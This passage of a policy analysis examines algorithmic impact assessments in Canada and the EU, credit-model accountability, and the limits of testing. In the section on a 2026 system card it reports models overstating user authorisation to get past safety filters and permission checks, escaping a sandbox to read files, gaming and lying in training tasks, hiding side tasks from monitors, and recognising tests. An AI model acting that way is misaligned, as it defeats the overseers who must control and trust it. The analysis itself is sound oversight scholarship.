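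The wording fits the first meaning best, but then the number that matters most to claimants, how many claims the model wrongly closes, is missing. It would be 2,000 if the model overlooks half of the claims that should change, and 200 if it overlooks one in twenty. Some of those mistakes would favour the claimant, because a recalculation can also lower a benefit. An error profile would separate these from the mistakes that harm claimants. The department could have compiled one by running the model on past claims that officers had already recalculated.

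Other answers in the 2024 assessment barely address the questions. The same two sentences about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload appear in reply to six questions, including why the department preferred automation and why the model will have little effect on people's rights, or on their equality, dignity and privacy. The department explains the small effect on ecosystems by saying that officers will have fewer revised claims to deal with. It reports both that the system interfaces with other IT systems and that the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other. A competent reviewer would probably have queried these answers. Selbst's worry that staff will treat the form as a set of boxes to tick fits this document better than the sceptics' worry about unexplainable models.

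### How the project moved down a level

The project's score rose from 27 points in 2023 to 30 in 2024, but its level fell from II to I. The level depends on a system's score as a share of the maximum, so the 2023 form must have had a lower maximum, and the change of form helped lower the project's level.

The department also changed some of its answers. In 2023 it reported that the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points to the project's score. In 2024 it reported that the project was not in such an area. It also reported in 2023 that the model replaces a decision a person would otherwise make, which added three points. In 2024 it reported that the model only supports an officer, which added two, even though the programme still uses the model to close claims. If the department had kept its answer about public scrutiny, the project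 would probably have stayed at Level II.

Meanwhile the project grew beyond the first assessment, which covered a single run on old claims. The department had justified its low ratings partly on the grounds that this was a one-time decision about claims that were no longer active. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog* (2023) reports that the model helped complete more than 40,000 claims in July 2023 and that the project had gone through peer review. In the description accompanying the second assessment, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the department says it plans to keep using the model to reduce its inventories in the coming years.

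A department that has just had a model reviewed has some reason not to repeat the review. The loss of public notice is more serious because it weakens one of the safeguards in the 2024 assessment, that an officer will do the recalculation if a claimant asks about her file. At Level I the department no longer had to tell the public about the model, and few people will ask about a recalculation if they don't know that a model has closed it.

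### Readable rules that applicants may not read

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada assessed two work permit tools that use no machine learning, which makes the assessment useful for separating deliberate from technical opacity. According to the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), staff wrote the tools' rules themselves. The tools find routine applications from people already in Canada and declare those applicants eligible. They cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. Officers review more complex applications and make the final decision in every case.

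The project scored 52 points and was at Level II. It got no points for difficulty of explanation, which seems right, and none for the statement that the algorithm "will be a (trade) secret". Yet elsewhere on the form the department wrote that the rules "may not be disclosed to the public", to protect the integrity of the immigration system. The spreadsheets that show officers how the tools sorted each application are also confidential. The official may have been thinking only of commercial secrets, but the brackets around "trade" suggest a wider question. Either way, the project got the same score for secrecy as a system with its rules on a website would.

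The department presumably keeps the rules secret because people would tailor their applications to them. Cofone and Strandburg's test can be applied to this reason. The department wrote that the rules use only facts with a clear link to the legal requirements. If so, applicants who changed their circumstances to satisfy the rules would often become eligible in reality, rather than just appear eligible. The argument for secrecy is stronger where the tools look for known security or criminal concerns, since publishing those signs would help people hide them. The department could have made this distinction on the form and published the rules that were safe to publish.

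The department also reasoned that tools which can only approve people cause no negative effects themselves. This overlooks the delay for applicants whose cases the tools wrongly classify as complex. They will wait longer than others with equally simple cases and may lose a job offer in the meantime. The department monitors whether officers agree with the tools' approvals and believes this prevents bias, but that check only catches people who were wrongly given the quick route. To find those who were wrongly denied it, the department would have to examine the applications that the tools sent to officers.

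Immigration lawyers read these assessments closely because they are the main public source of information about the department's automated systems. William Tao, a lawyer Kaye interviewed, has criticised the process, but he was surprised in 2024 when the department published a companion analysis of a tool that sorts applications for a youth work programme. Lawyers had asked for such analyses before, with little success. This one revealed that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised an applicant. A lawyer who knows that country of origin affects the result can ask the department to justify using it, even if she never sees the tool's rules.

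### Evidence from larger collections

Other assessments may be better or worse than the examples above. Benoit Deshaies, an official who helps run the Canadian scheme, told Kaye that quality varied but had improved over five years. Departments used to leave the form to their IT staff, who might know little about law or human rights. He and his colleague Dawn Hall found that assessments got better when lawyers and specialists in the subject took part. Deshaies also thought it helped when departments consulted his team, which they don't have to do. Both officials have an interest in the scheme's success, but their account fits the Employment Insurance forms, where the weak answers are mostly about people rather than software. The start page for the 2024 version, Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, gives an estimated completion time of "at least 35 minutes", though a team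 could easily spend two hours explaining its 90 per cent figure.

In a larger study, *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed a different kind of document, the Canadian government's register of its AI systems, published in November 2025. For all 409 entries, from 42 organisations, they counted the facts in the structured fields, then classified the written descriptions by what departments had disclosed about data, uncertainty, training and the role of human judgement. They found that 86 per cent of the systems were for use inside government, and that for 24.4 per cent the department had not specified what data the system used.

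Departments described pilots and experiments as provisional, but they presented many established systems as accurate, reliable or efficient, even for tasks like checking identity documents, where errors are common. For other systems, they mentioned no risks or limitations. They also rarely explained how they train staff to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Das and colleagues conclude that such a register makes systems visible without helping anyone contest what those systems do.

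The study supports the charge of false assurance, but its evidence has limits. Das and colleagues read only the register, so a department that did not mention training may still have provided it. One author did the initial classification and discussed it with the other three, but they did not measure agreement between independent readers. A register is also meant to be shorter than an assessment. The OECD, which tracks AI policy, describes this register as an early version assembled from existing sources, including AIAs.

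In the register, the department describes the Employment Insurance model as "identifying cases where a recalculation will not result in any change". Only the assessments disclose that the model makes mistakes, and only the 2023 assessment gives the cost of those mistakes. Despite their faults, the assessments disclose more than the register does, but there are far fewer of them. This is partly because departments use many of the registered systems to search documents or draft text, not to decide anything about a member of the public, and the duty to complete an AIA applies only to automated decisions.

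Companies also carry out assessments. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues report conducting 107 with people who build personalisation, recommendation and subscription systems at a large online company, nearly five times as many as Canadian departments had published by August 2024. They studied what practitioners struggle with and need, a subject on which they found little earlier research. They also see a risk in the lack of an industry standard. In Canada, readers can at least compare two departments' answers to the same question, which is how they can notice the odd change in the Employment Insurance project's level.

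### A pilot project in San José

Data & Society has tried having the people affected shape an assessment. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes a community-based assessment of a city pilot in San José, California, that used computer vision, software that recognises things in images. During the pilot, a front-page newspaper story revealed the project to the public.

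Residents can have an opinion on what their city should use cameras to look for without understanding a vision model's weights, but they need to know that the pilot exists and what it is for. A newspaper can report both in a morning. An assessment takes longer, and Young and Kneese ask who pays for it and what an organisation does with the evidence. In the terms that Metcalf and colleagues borrow from Mark Bovens, a city's voters are a forum that can impose consequences, but even a careful assessment does not inform them if it reaches only the officials who commissioned it.

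## Whether those who must assess a system can get the evidence

The Canadian departments described above had built their own tools, so an official who couldn't complete part of the form could usually have asked a colleague. When an organisation buys a system, the provider may not share everything it knows and may not know everything about the system. If a question goes unanswered, the buyer may be unable to tell whether the provider knows the answer.

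### A loan refusal with three companies behind it

Suppose a European bank buys a credit model from a small software firm, which made it by further training a large developer's general-purpose language model on 200,000 past loans. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 100 based on a year of her bank transactions. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 60, and an applicant who scored 54 asks why she was refused.

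In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation is responsible for a decision such as a refused loan. Reconstructing the decision is harder, because each company in the chain may hold only part of the evidence, and the one that has to explain the result often lacks what it needs.

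The EU's Court of Justice faced the same problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It observed that a lender who buys a score generally cannot explain how the agency calculated it. It held that the agency's scoring is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score, so applicants can put their questions to the agency. SCHUFA had calculated its own scores, however, while the bank's supplier has a supplier of its own.

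### What European law asks of the bank

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This explicitly includes systematic, extensive automated evaluations that lead to decisions with serious effects on people, such as a credit score that decides who gets a loan. A bank using such a score must describe what it will do with the data and why, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out its safeguards. If a credit-scoring firm handles applicants' data on the bank's behalf, the GDPR also requires the firm to help with the assessment, but only as far as the information available to it allows.

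Article 27 of the AI Act adds a duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up text of the Act, the duty falls on public bodies, on private companies that provide public services, and on anyone who uses a high-risk system to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt. An ordinary private employer that buys a model to screen job applicants does not have to carry out a FRIA, even though the Act also classifies hiring systems as high-risk.

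Before it first uses the system, the bank must record:

1. the processes in which it will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

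The deployer then sends a completed template to the national market surveillance authority. A public authority must also enter a summary of its findings in an EU database, but a private bank does not have to, so the applicant who scored 54 may never see any of the assessment. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU objects that the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a self-assessment with few procedural requirements apart from submitting the template.

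None of this part is compulsory yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that Fazlioglu dates to 27 July 2026 in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Even after those dates, a provider that lawfully sold one copy of a system before the duties began can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A bank could therefore buy a credit model in 2029 from a maker that doesn't have to give it any of the new information.

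The Omnibus also lets the bank reuse parts of its data protection assessment in the FRIA. This saves work, but copying a passage from one document to the other adds no evidence.

### What the two suppliers must hand over

The Act requires the credit firm to write two documents. One of them, the instructions for use, goes to the bank. It must state the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy, and any "known or foreseeable" circumstances in which the system could endanger people's rights. It must cover accuracy for particular groups only "when appropriate", and the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable". If the system has no such ability, the firm has little to report under that heading.

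The technical documentation covers much more. In it, the firm must explain its main design choices and assumptions, what it designed the system to optimise, where the training data came from and how staff labelled them. The firm must also include signed and dated test reports, and state the system's accuracy for the groups it intends the system to be used on. This is most of what Selbst and other defenders of process transparency ask for. But the firm writes the documentation for the authorities, and the bank has no general right to read it. For credit scoring, the firm also checks its own compliance, so possibly nobody outside the firm will read the documentation unless an authority asks for it.

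The developer of the general-purpose model has also had duties since August 2025, and here too the authorities can get a fuller document than the credit firm. If they request it, the developer must describe its training methods, its key design choices and the measures it took to detect biases in the data. The firm gets a shorter list, which includes the model's architecture, its number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. The number of parameters won't help the firm find out how the model interprets an applicant's transfers to relatives abroad.

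*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) finds the same gap in hiring software. It describes the information on the shorter list as only high-level, and argues that the fuller document would help firms that build on these models meet their own obligations. The EU's voluntary code of practice encourages model developers to record known limitations, but largely keeps to the same two lists.

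The Act itself supports a counterargument, because the shorter list is only a minimum. The developer's information must also give the firm a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable it to comply with the Act. A firm could argue that it can't comply without group-level test results and is therefore entitled to them. The developer could reply that the same provision protects trade secrets. Until an authority or a court decides how much a "good understanding" requires, the outcome will probably favor the company that needs the other less, which is usually the developer when the credit firm is small.

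### Who holds the evidence about the credit model

The bank can do some of the assessment alone. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an unofficial guidance note for EU-funded research, separates planning, scoping and identifying risks from analysing and managing them. This roughly matches the division between what the bank knows and what it has to ask for. Its staff know who applies for loans and what happens to a family that cannot replace a broken boiler. But the Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and the bank needs figures from the firm to estimate the probability.

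| What the bank needs to know | Who has the evidence | What reaches the bank |
|---|---|---|
| How staff will use the score and who can overrule it | The bank | It has this already |
| How accurate the model is overall | The credit firm | A figure in the instructions for use |
| How accurate it is for particular groups | The credit firm, if it tested this | Figures "when appropriate" |
| How well it predicts repayment by the bank's own customers | Nobody, until the bank runs it on old loans | Whatever the bank finds |
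| How many people it wrongly refuses | Nobody, because refused applicants have no loan to repay | Nothing, unless the bank experiments |
| What the general-purpose model learned from | The model developer | A public summary |
| Which version produced a given score | The two suppliers, if they kept records | Whatever the contract provides |
| Why an applicant scored 54 | Nobody has a full account | Whatever explanation the product offers |

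The row on particular groups may combine both barriers. The firm might have the error rates for applicants born abroad and withhold them, or it might never have calculated them because lenders didn't record birthplace. In the second case, a right of access would not get the bank any figures. The Omnibus makes the figures easier to produce by allowing a deployer to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for discrimination, though it doesn't oblige the bank to look. The deployer may process such data only if this is strictly necessary and other data would not do, and it must delete the data afterwards.

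The bank can't tell from its ordinary records how many of its refusals were wrongful. Say it receives 10,000 applications and grants 7,000. In time it learns which of the 7,000 borrowers repaid, but not which of the other 3,000 would have. This would be true even if the bank kept nothing secret and used a model of five readable rules. To find out, it could lend to 300 of the refused applicants, chosen at random. If 240 of them repaid, it could estimate that about 2,400 of the 3,000 refusals were mistakes. The other 60 loans might cost it €240,000 at €4,000 each, less the interest that the 240 paid. Article 27 has no equivalent of the old American rule on missing environmental information, which would have made an agency ask whether that cost was exorbitant.

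The bank may also lose evidence that was once available. Jankov and Piernot point out that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt (the instructions sent to the model with the data), the thresholds or any later processing. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and deployers must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. But its general rules don't specifically list the prompt or the model version as things to record. If the developer replaced its model in August and nobody recorded the change, the bank can't rerun the application refused in July on the system that refused it.

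Some organisations would struggle to assess a system even with a complete file. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people who develop, sell and use such systems, and found that many did not know how to assess or reduce the risks to fundamental rights systematically. According to eucrim, a European criminal law journal, the same report found that many organisations had no structured method for rights other than data protection and non-discrimination. Organisations without a method may rely on a supplier's assurance instead. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an interview study of people in industry, found that organisations relied on other companies' claims of compliance, often without verifying them. Article 27 makes this possible, because in similar cases the bank may rely on an impact assessment that the provider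 has already carried out.

### What the American state laws would add

Three American states have passed laws on the largest AI developers, which might include the company behind the bank's credit model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to the news site The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

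None of these laws requires a developer to explain how its model produces an output, and they address a different kind of harm. California's law covers catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, so a developer could comply without testing how its model reads bank statements. An American bank using the model would still have to give a rejected applicant accurate reasons under the credit rules described earlier, and these laws would do little to help the bank find them.

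Still, anyone can read a published framework, whereas most European documentation goes to a single customer or authority. The Illinois audits also bring an outsider into the developer's offices every year, which European law does not require of companies that make credit models.

### How much access rights and contracts could fix

On an optimistic reading, most of the gap comes from bad arrangements, because somebody already has, or could cheaply produce, the evidence for most of the table's rows. The AI Act requires the credit firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs to comply, and the Omnibus has explicitly added suppliers of AI models to this rule. The EU's AI Office may publish model terms for these contracts. The bank is not a party to them, but it can demand similar terms from the credit firm, such as error rates by group,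 a trial on 5,000 of the bank's own old loans, a record of the version behind every score, and a month's notice before any update. A large bank can refuse to buy without these terms.

The Omnibus also describes what fuller access could include. If a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use, the law treats that company as the new provider. The original provider must then supply sufficient technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Trade secrets remain protected. A bank that sold the credit model under its own brand would therefore have a stronger claim to evidence than one that only used it, though it would take on all of a provider's duties. If providers can safely give this material to the first bank,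 it is hard to see why they could not give the second more of it in confidence.

Not all of the missing information is worth pursuing. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) warns against demanding that a deployer document every item in a training collection drawn from the whole web, because the Act doesn't require this and the deployer doesn't control the data. Listing billions of web pages would hardly improve the bank's FRIA. Testing whether the model misreads remittances would be more useful.

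The pessimistic reading starts with the last row of the table, where even the weights would not give the bank a full account of the 54. The law's wording reflects this limit. The credit firm must pass on "known or foreseeable" dangers, but it can't pass on a fault it hasn't discovered. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies building on a general-purpose model depend on assurances from its developer about how it behaves. A developer can sincerely assure a customer that it has found no bias in how the model reads bank statements, even if it has never looked for any.

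The importance of access to a system's workings depends on what the applicant needs. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a cheap contract after an automated credit check. When the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on her case in February 2025, it said that a complex formula would not adequately explain the decision, but that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the protected information to the authority or court, which decides what the applicant may see.

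The credit firm can find out what lowered an applicant's score without understanding its model. It reruns the file without two payments that the software classified as gambling, and the score rises from 54 to 63. The applicant can then show that the payments were for her son's football club. But this works only if someone thinks to test those payments and the bank still has the version of the model that scored her. The test also doesn't show how many other parents' football fees the model has misclassified.

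Access would therefore help this applicant a good deal, but in the bank's assessment of everyone else it would mainly separate the questions that a supplier had refused to answer from those that nobody could answer. The six items in Article 27 don't expressly require the bank to make this distinction or to list what it failed to find out. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), which the civil-society group wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce the exercise to a checklist "inherently dangerous". If the official template had a column for gaps and their causes, as the housing office's table does, it would at least be harder to tick a box where an answer is missing.

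## Whether testing a model can replace an explanation of it

The credit firm in the loan example cannot explain a score of 54, but it can run its model on thousands of old loans and count the mistakes. Some people think that good enough tests make an explanation unnecessary, and they usually use examples from medicine to argue this.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain. They have used lithium for about half a century, and nobody is certain why it steadies patients' moods. Evidence that the drugs worked was enough for doctors to prescribe them.

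Patients have sometimes fared worse because doctors trusted an explanation. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, because a theory implied that this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. In a different trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of vitamin supplements that researchers expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer, and dying, than in the comparison group.

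Some philosophers apply this lesson to software. They argue that a hospital harms patients, through missed diagnoses and needless tests, if it chooses a readable model over a more accurate opaque one. They would let the hospital use the opaque model, but only for the task researchers had tested it on, after a trial comparing it with ordinary care, and with regular checks afterwards.

They also have an answer to the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma. They argue that the program's prediction was right for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who could go home. They conclude that people should test a model on the exact decision it will support. But to test that decision, a hospital would have had to send some asthmatics home and count the deaths. The researchers found the danger without harming anyone, by reading a rule.

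A model can also do well in tests without helping anyone. Suppose caseworkers decide 80 per cent of applications correctly on their own and the model decides 90 per cent correctly. If the caseworkers distrust the model and follow it only when it agrees with them, the office will still get 80 per cent right. Defenders of interpretable models in medicine warn that doctors may react this way to advice when they cannot see the reasons for it, so a slightly less accurate model that they can interpret could do patients more good. A trial could settle the matter for a particular hospital if it measured the results of doctors and model together. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks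 an explanation.

### The conditions behind a drug trial

Doctors can apply the result of a drug trial to their next patient because the trial meets several conditions. A deployer testing a model with one narrow task can meet most of these conditions, but the provider of a chatbot can meet few.

| | A drug | The rent-support model | A general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | One illness, at a stated dose | One decision about one benefit | Whatever users ask |
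| Test cases | Patients similar to those who will take it | A random sample of real applications | Mostly questions and scenarios that testers devise |
| Result measured | Recovery, survival, side effects | Wrongful refusals and payments | A grade for the answer, seldom what the user did with it |
| Follow-up | Reports from doctors after approval | A new sample every six months | Monitoring of some conversations |
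| Changes after the test | The pill stays the same | The provider may retrain the model | The provider may change the model or its safeguards |

Even drug trials meet the second condition imperfectly. Patients in an ordinary clinic are often older than those in the trial or have other illnesses, and doctors use their judgement to adjust the treatment. But doctors know roughly how their patients differ from the trial's, whereas a chatbot's provider may not know who its users are.

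The last condition can fail within weeks. After publishing a system card for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic changed a safeguard that applies when users ask for help developing advanced language models. The new safeguard passes the request to a different model. Anthropic corrected the card, but anyone who had tested Fable 5 on such requests would have had to repeat the tests.

### What a clean run of tests proves

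Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and see no failures. If *p* is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

If a model fails once in a thousand uses or more, testers have at most about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials. So if they see none, statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is 3/*n*.

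The housing office might be satisfied with a limit of 0.1 per cent. If it handles 200 applications a week, that failure rate would mean one failure every five weeks, and caseworkers could look for it. A chatbot with a million uses a day could fail 1,000 times a day at the same rate. It may never fail, but the test cannot rule out 1,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in their 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

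The calculation also assumes that each trial provides new information. Testers often write a few scenarios and vary the wording. If their 3,000 trials were 100 versions each of 30 scenarios, and the model always treated the versions of a scenario alike, they would in effect have only 30 trials, and the upper limit would be nearly 10 per cent.

The tests must also resemble actual use. If one conversation in a hundred is with a tenant who writes in a second language about an eviction, and the model gives dangerously wrong advice in a fifth of these, then a million conversations a day would produce 2,000 failures, twice the supposed maximum. Testers who wrote all their questions in fluent English would see none of them.

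Random testing is even less informative about deliberate misuse. If only one prompt in ten million gets past a model's safeguards, 3,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it. But an attacker searches for a prompt that works, and once she posts it online, anyone can use it. Developers therefore also hire people to attack their models, but what these people find depends on their skill and patience, and their failure to break in can't be used to calculate an upper limit on other attackers' chances of success.

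Models can also sometimes recognise a test, in which case a run without failures shows only how they behave when they detect testing. More trials of the same kind would measure that behaviour more precisely, but would not show how the models behave when they detect no test. The testers would need separate evidence that the model behaves the same way in both cases, which cheema calls "evaluation invariance".

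### From test results to harm in one system card

The system cards that stand in for impact assessments of general-purpose models consist largely of test results. Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It includes tests in seven areas, from weapons and hacking to the model's own welfare. Anthropic ran most of these tests itself.

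The biology tests include designing RNA sequences and predicting how well altered versions of a virus's shell will package their contents. From these and other results, Anthropic concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This second conclusion is relevant to the risk of new weapons only because Anthropic considers expertise the limiting factor. Testing the model cannot establish whether it is, because that depends on people, laboratories and materials, so a reader who wants to check needs evidence from outside the card.

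In another test, the model planned and ran a simulated influence campaign. A version without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless classifies the result as inconclusive because the test now seems too easy to reveal differences between strong models, and because the targets were simulated people. Nobody knows how far the model's success at persuading them carries over to voters.

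Some of the evidence comes from real use by Anthropic's staff, which makes it better than evidence from a simulation. Monitoring found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some rarer violations made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and the model committed them to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. But 0.01 per cent of a million outputs is still 100, and the figure includes only detected violations, so if monitoring caught half of them, the true rate would be twice as high.

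Anthropic also reports that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection and at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning. It takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic found no strategic deception or deliberate underperformance in its monitoring, and the card gives no reason to think there was any. But a model that is better at avoiding detection would also leave fewer signs of either, so the lack of findings is less reassuring than it would be for a less capable model.

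Anthropic's overall risk rating depends on more than the new model's scores. The company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests made it less certain. During outside testing of the new model, a partner also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off part of a computer where it was supposed to work, and read files outside. Anthropic rates that incident as low in severity.

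Other results matter more to a housing office that wants to build a tenants' helpline on the model. On factual questions asked without access to sources, the model declines to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gives more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. A tenant who asks about a deadline might be better off hearing "I don't know" than a wrong date, and the office can see the increase in wrong answers only if they are reported separately from the net score.

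Anthropic also found that the model handled harmful requests better on its own website, where it receives extra safety instructions. An office that connected the model to its helpline without such instructions could not count on the same result. None of the card's headings concerns decisions about benefits, housing or credit, so the office would have to test for wrongful refusals itself.

### Why a capability is not a risk

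The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls the general problem an "evaluation gap" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Test results from before a model's release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. Standard tests often overstate a model's usefulness, because real tasks are messier. They can also understate its danger, because models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

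Testing is difficult partly because people read a model's results as they would a person's. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly count the people in a photograph. Bengio and colleagues found that leading models could excel at hard tasks and fail at some that seem simpler, so a model's success on one task is weaker evidence about the next than a person's would be. Their evidence ends in late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, but a tester still has to show that a skill carries over to a new task.

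*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standards that engineers use for dangerous products, which, like the AI Act, define risk by the probability and severity of harm. A capability test measures neither. If a model's score on an exam about toxins rises from 60 to 80 per cent, the risk might not change, because people who want to poison others still cannot get the ingredients. It might also rise sharply, if the new correct answers include the one step that such people could not work out. To tell these cases apart, an assessor has to know who would misuse the model, what stops them now, and how many people they could hurt. Bengio and colleagues report that it remains hard to assess how much material obstacles still hinder people who want biological or chemical weapons.

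Product engineers normally begin with the intended use. That is difficult for general-purpose models, and Ziosi and colleagues add that assessors must also consider foreseeable misuse. Methods for doing so are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools it can use and the other systems it works with. A model that can only describe a cyberattack becomes more dangerous when a customer lets it run programs. Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers have adopted system cards unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

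Developers can argue from a model's capabilities to its risks, but the argument needs premises that tests alone cannot supply. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from much of the rest. The argument also depends on Anthropic having thought of the important ways things could go wrong. Readers can dispute each of these steps, which they could not do with only an overall rating.

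Anthropic's case against severe hidden misalignment depends heavily on how its four arguments are combined. Each argument makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they support "very unlikely". Suppose each argument alone would reduce the odds to a fifth. If all four were independent, they would reduce the odds to 1/625 of their original value. But one argument concerns Anthropic's experience with earlier models, and another concerns its assessment of the present ones. If both rest on the same kinds of test, a problem those tests can't detect would weaken both. Counting the two as one argument would leave the odds at 1/125 of their original value, five times as high. Anthropic gives no such numbers, so readers have to judge how far the arguments overlap.

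Inconclusive tests can still be useful, because people can act on what a test failed to show. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. Similarly, the housing office avoids using a model on applicants with no fixed address because it has barely tested the model on them.

### What an assessor can establish with different access

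An outsider who wants to check a developer's results needs access to the model. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that an auditor who can only send a model questions and read its answers cannot audit it rigorously. They distinguished this kind of access from access to the model's internals and access to material about how the developer built it.

| Access | What the assessor can establish | What she still cannot establish |
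|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | That a fault exists, how often it occurs in the cases she tries, and which changes to the input remove it | That the model has no other faults, or that it had not met her questions in training |
| Outputs and internals | Also which parts of the model contribute to a known fault, and whether it retains knowledge that it no longer shows | Where the fault came from, or a complete account of the model |
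| Training records as well | Also which people the data leave out, which behaviour the developer rewarded, and whether test questions were in the training data | How the model will behave in every situation that nobody has tried |

A model's outputs are enough to prove that something is wrong. Anyone who reruns a loan application without two misread payments and sees the score rise has learned that those payments lowered it. Outsiders learn more if the developer gives them suitable versions of the model. For example, Anthropic lets some external evaluators test versions of its models with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Refusals are less likely to hide a model's abilities when it hasn't had that training.

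Training records can reveal that a test was worthless. If the 3,000 test questions and their answers were in the training data, a run without errors may show only that the model remembers them. Unusually good answers could make the assessor suspect this, and the weights might give her further hints, but a search of the data could show whether the questions and answers were there. Records also help her decide what to test. The Fable 5.1 card has a section of about seven pages on Anthropic's own review of training data, including cases in which the model gamed its training tasks or lied in them. An outside tester who saw the underlying records would know which tasks had taught the model to cheat, and could write similar tests.

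More access to a model does not always produce a better assessment. An assessor with a week to study the model's weights may learn less about how many tenants get wrong advice than one with a good sample of real cases. The housing office could find the gap between its two groups of applicants from the model's outputs alone because it had reliable answers to compare with those outputs. A model's internals and training records matter most when nobody has such answers, or when the fault may appear only in situations that the tests do not reproduce.

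### What outside evaluators saw in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, discloses which materials developers let it see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it both redacted and unredacted drafts. For its March review of the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again had an unredacted copy, and it thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

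In a less favourable review in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. METR thought Anthropic's survey of people about their use of its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, and objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other problems. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

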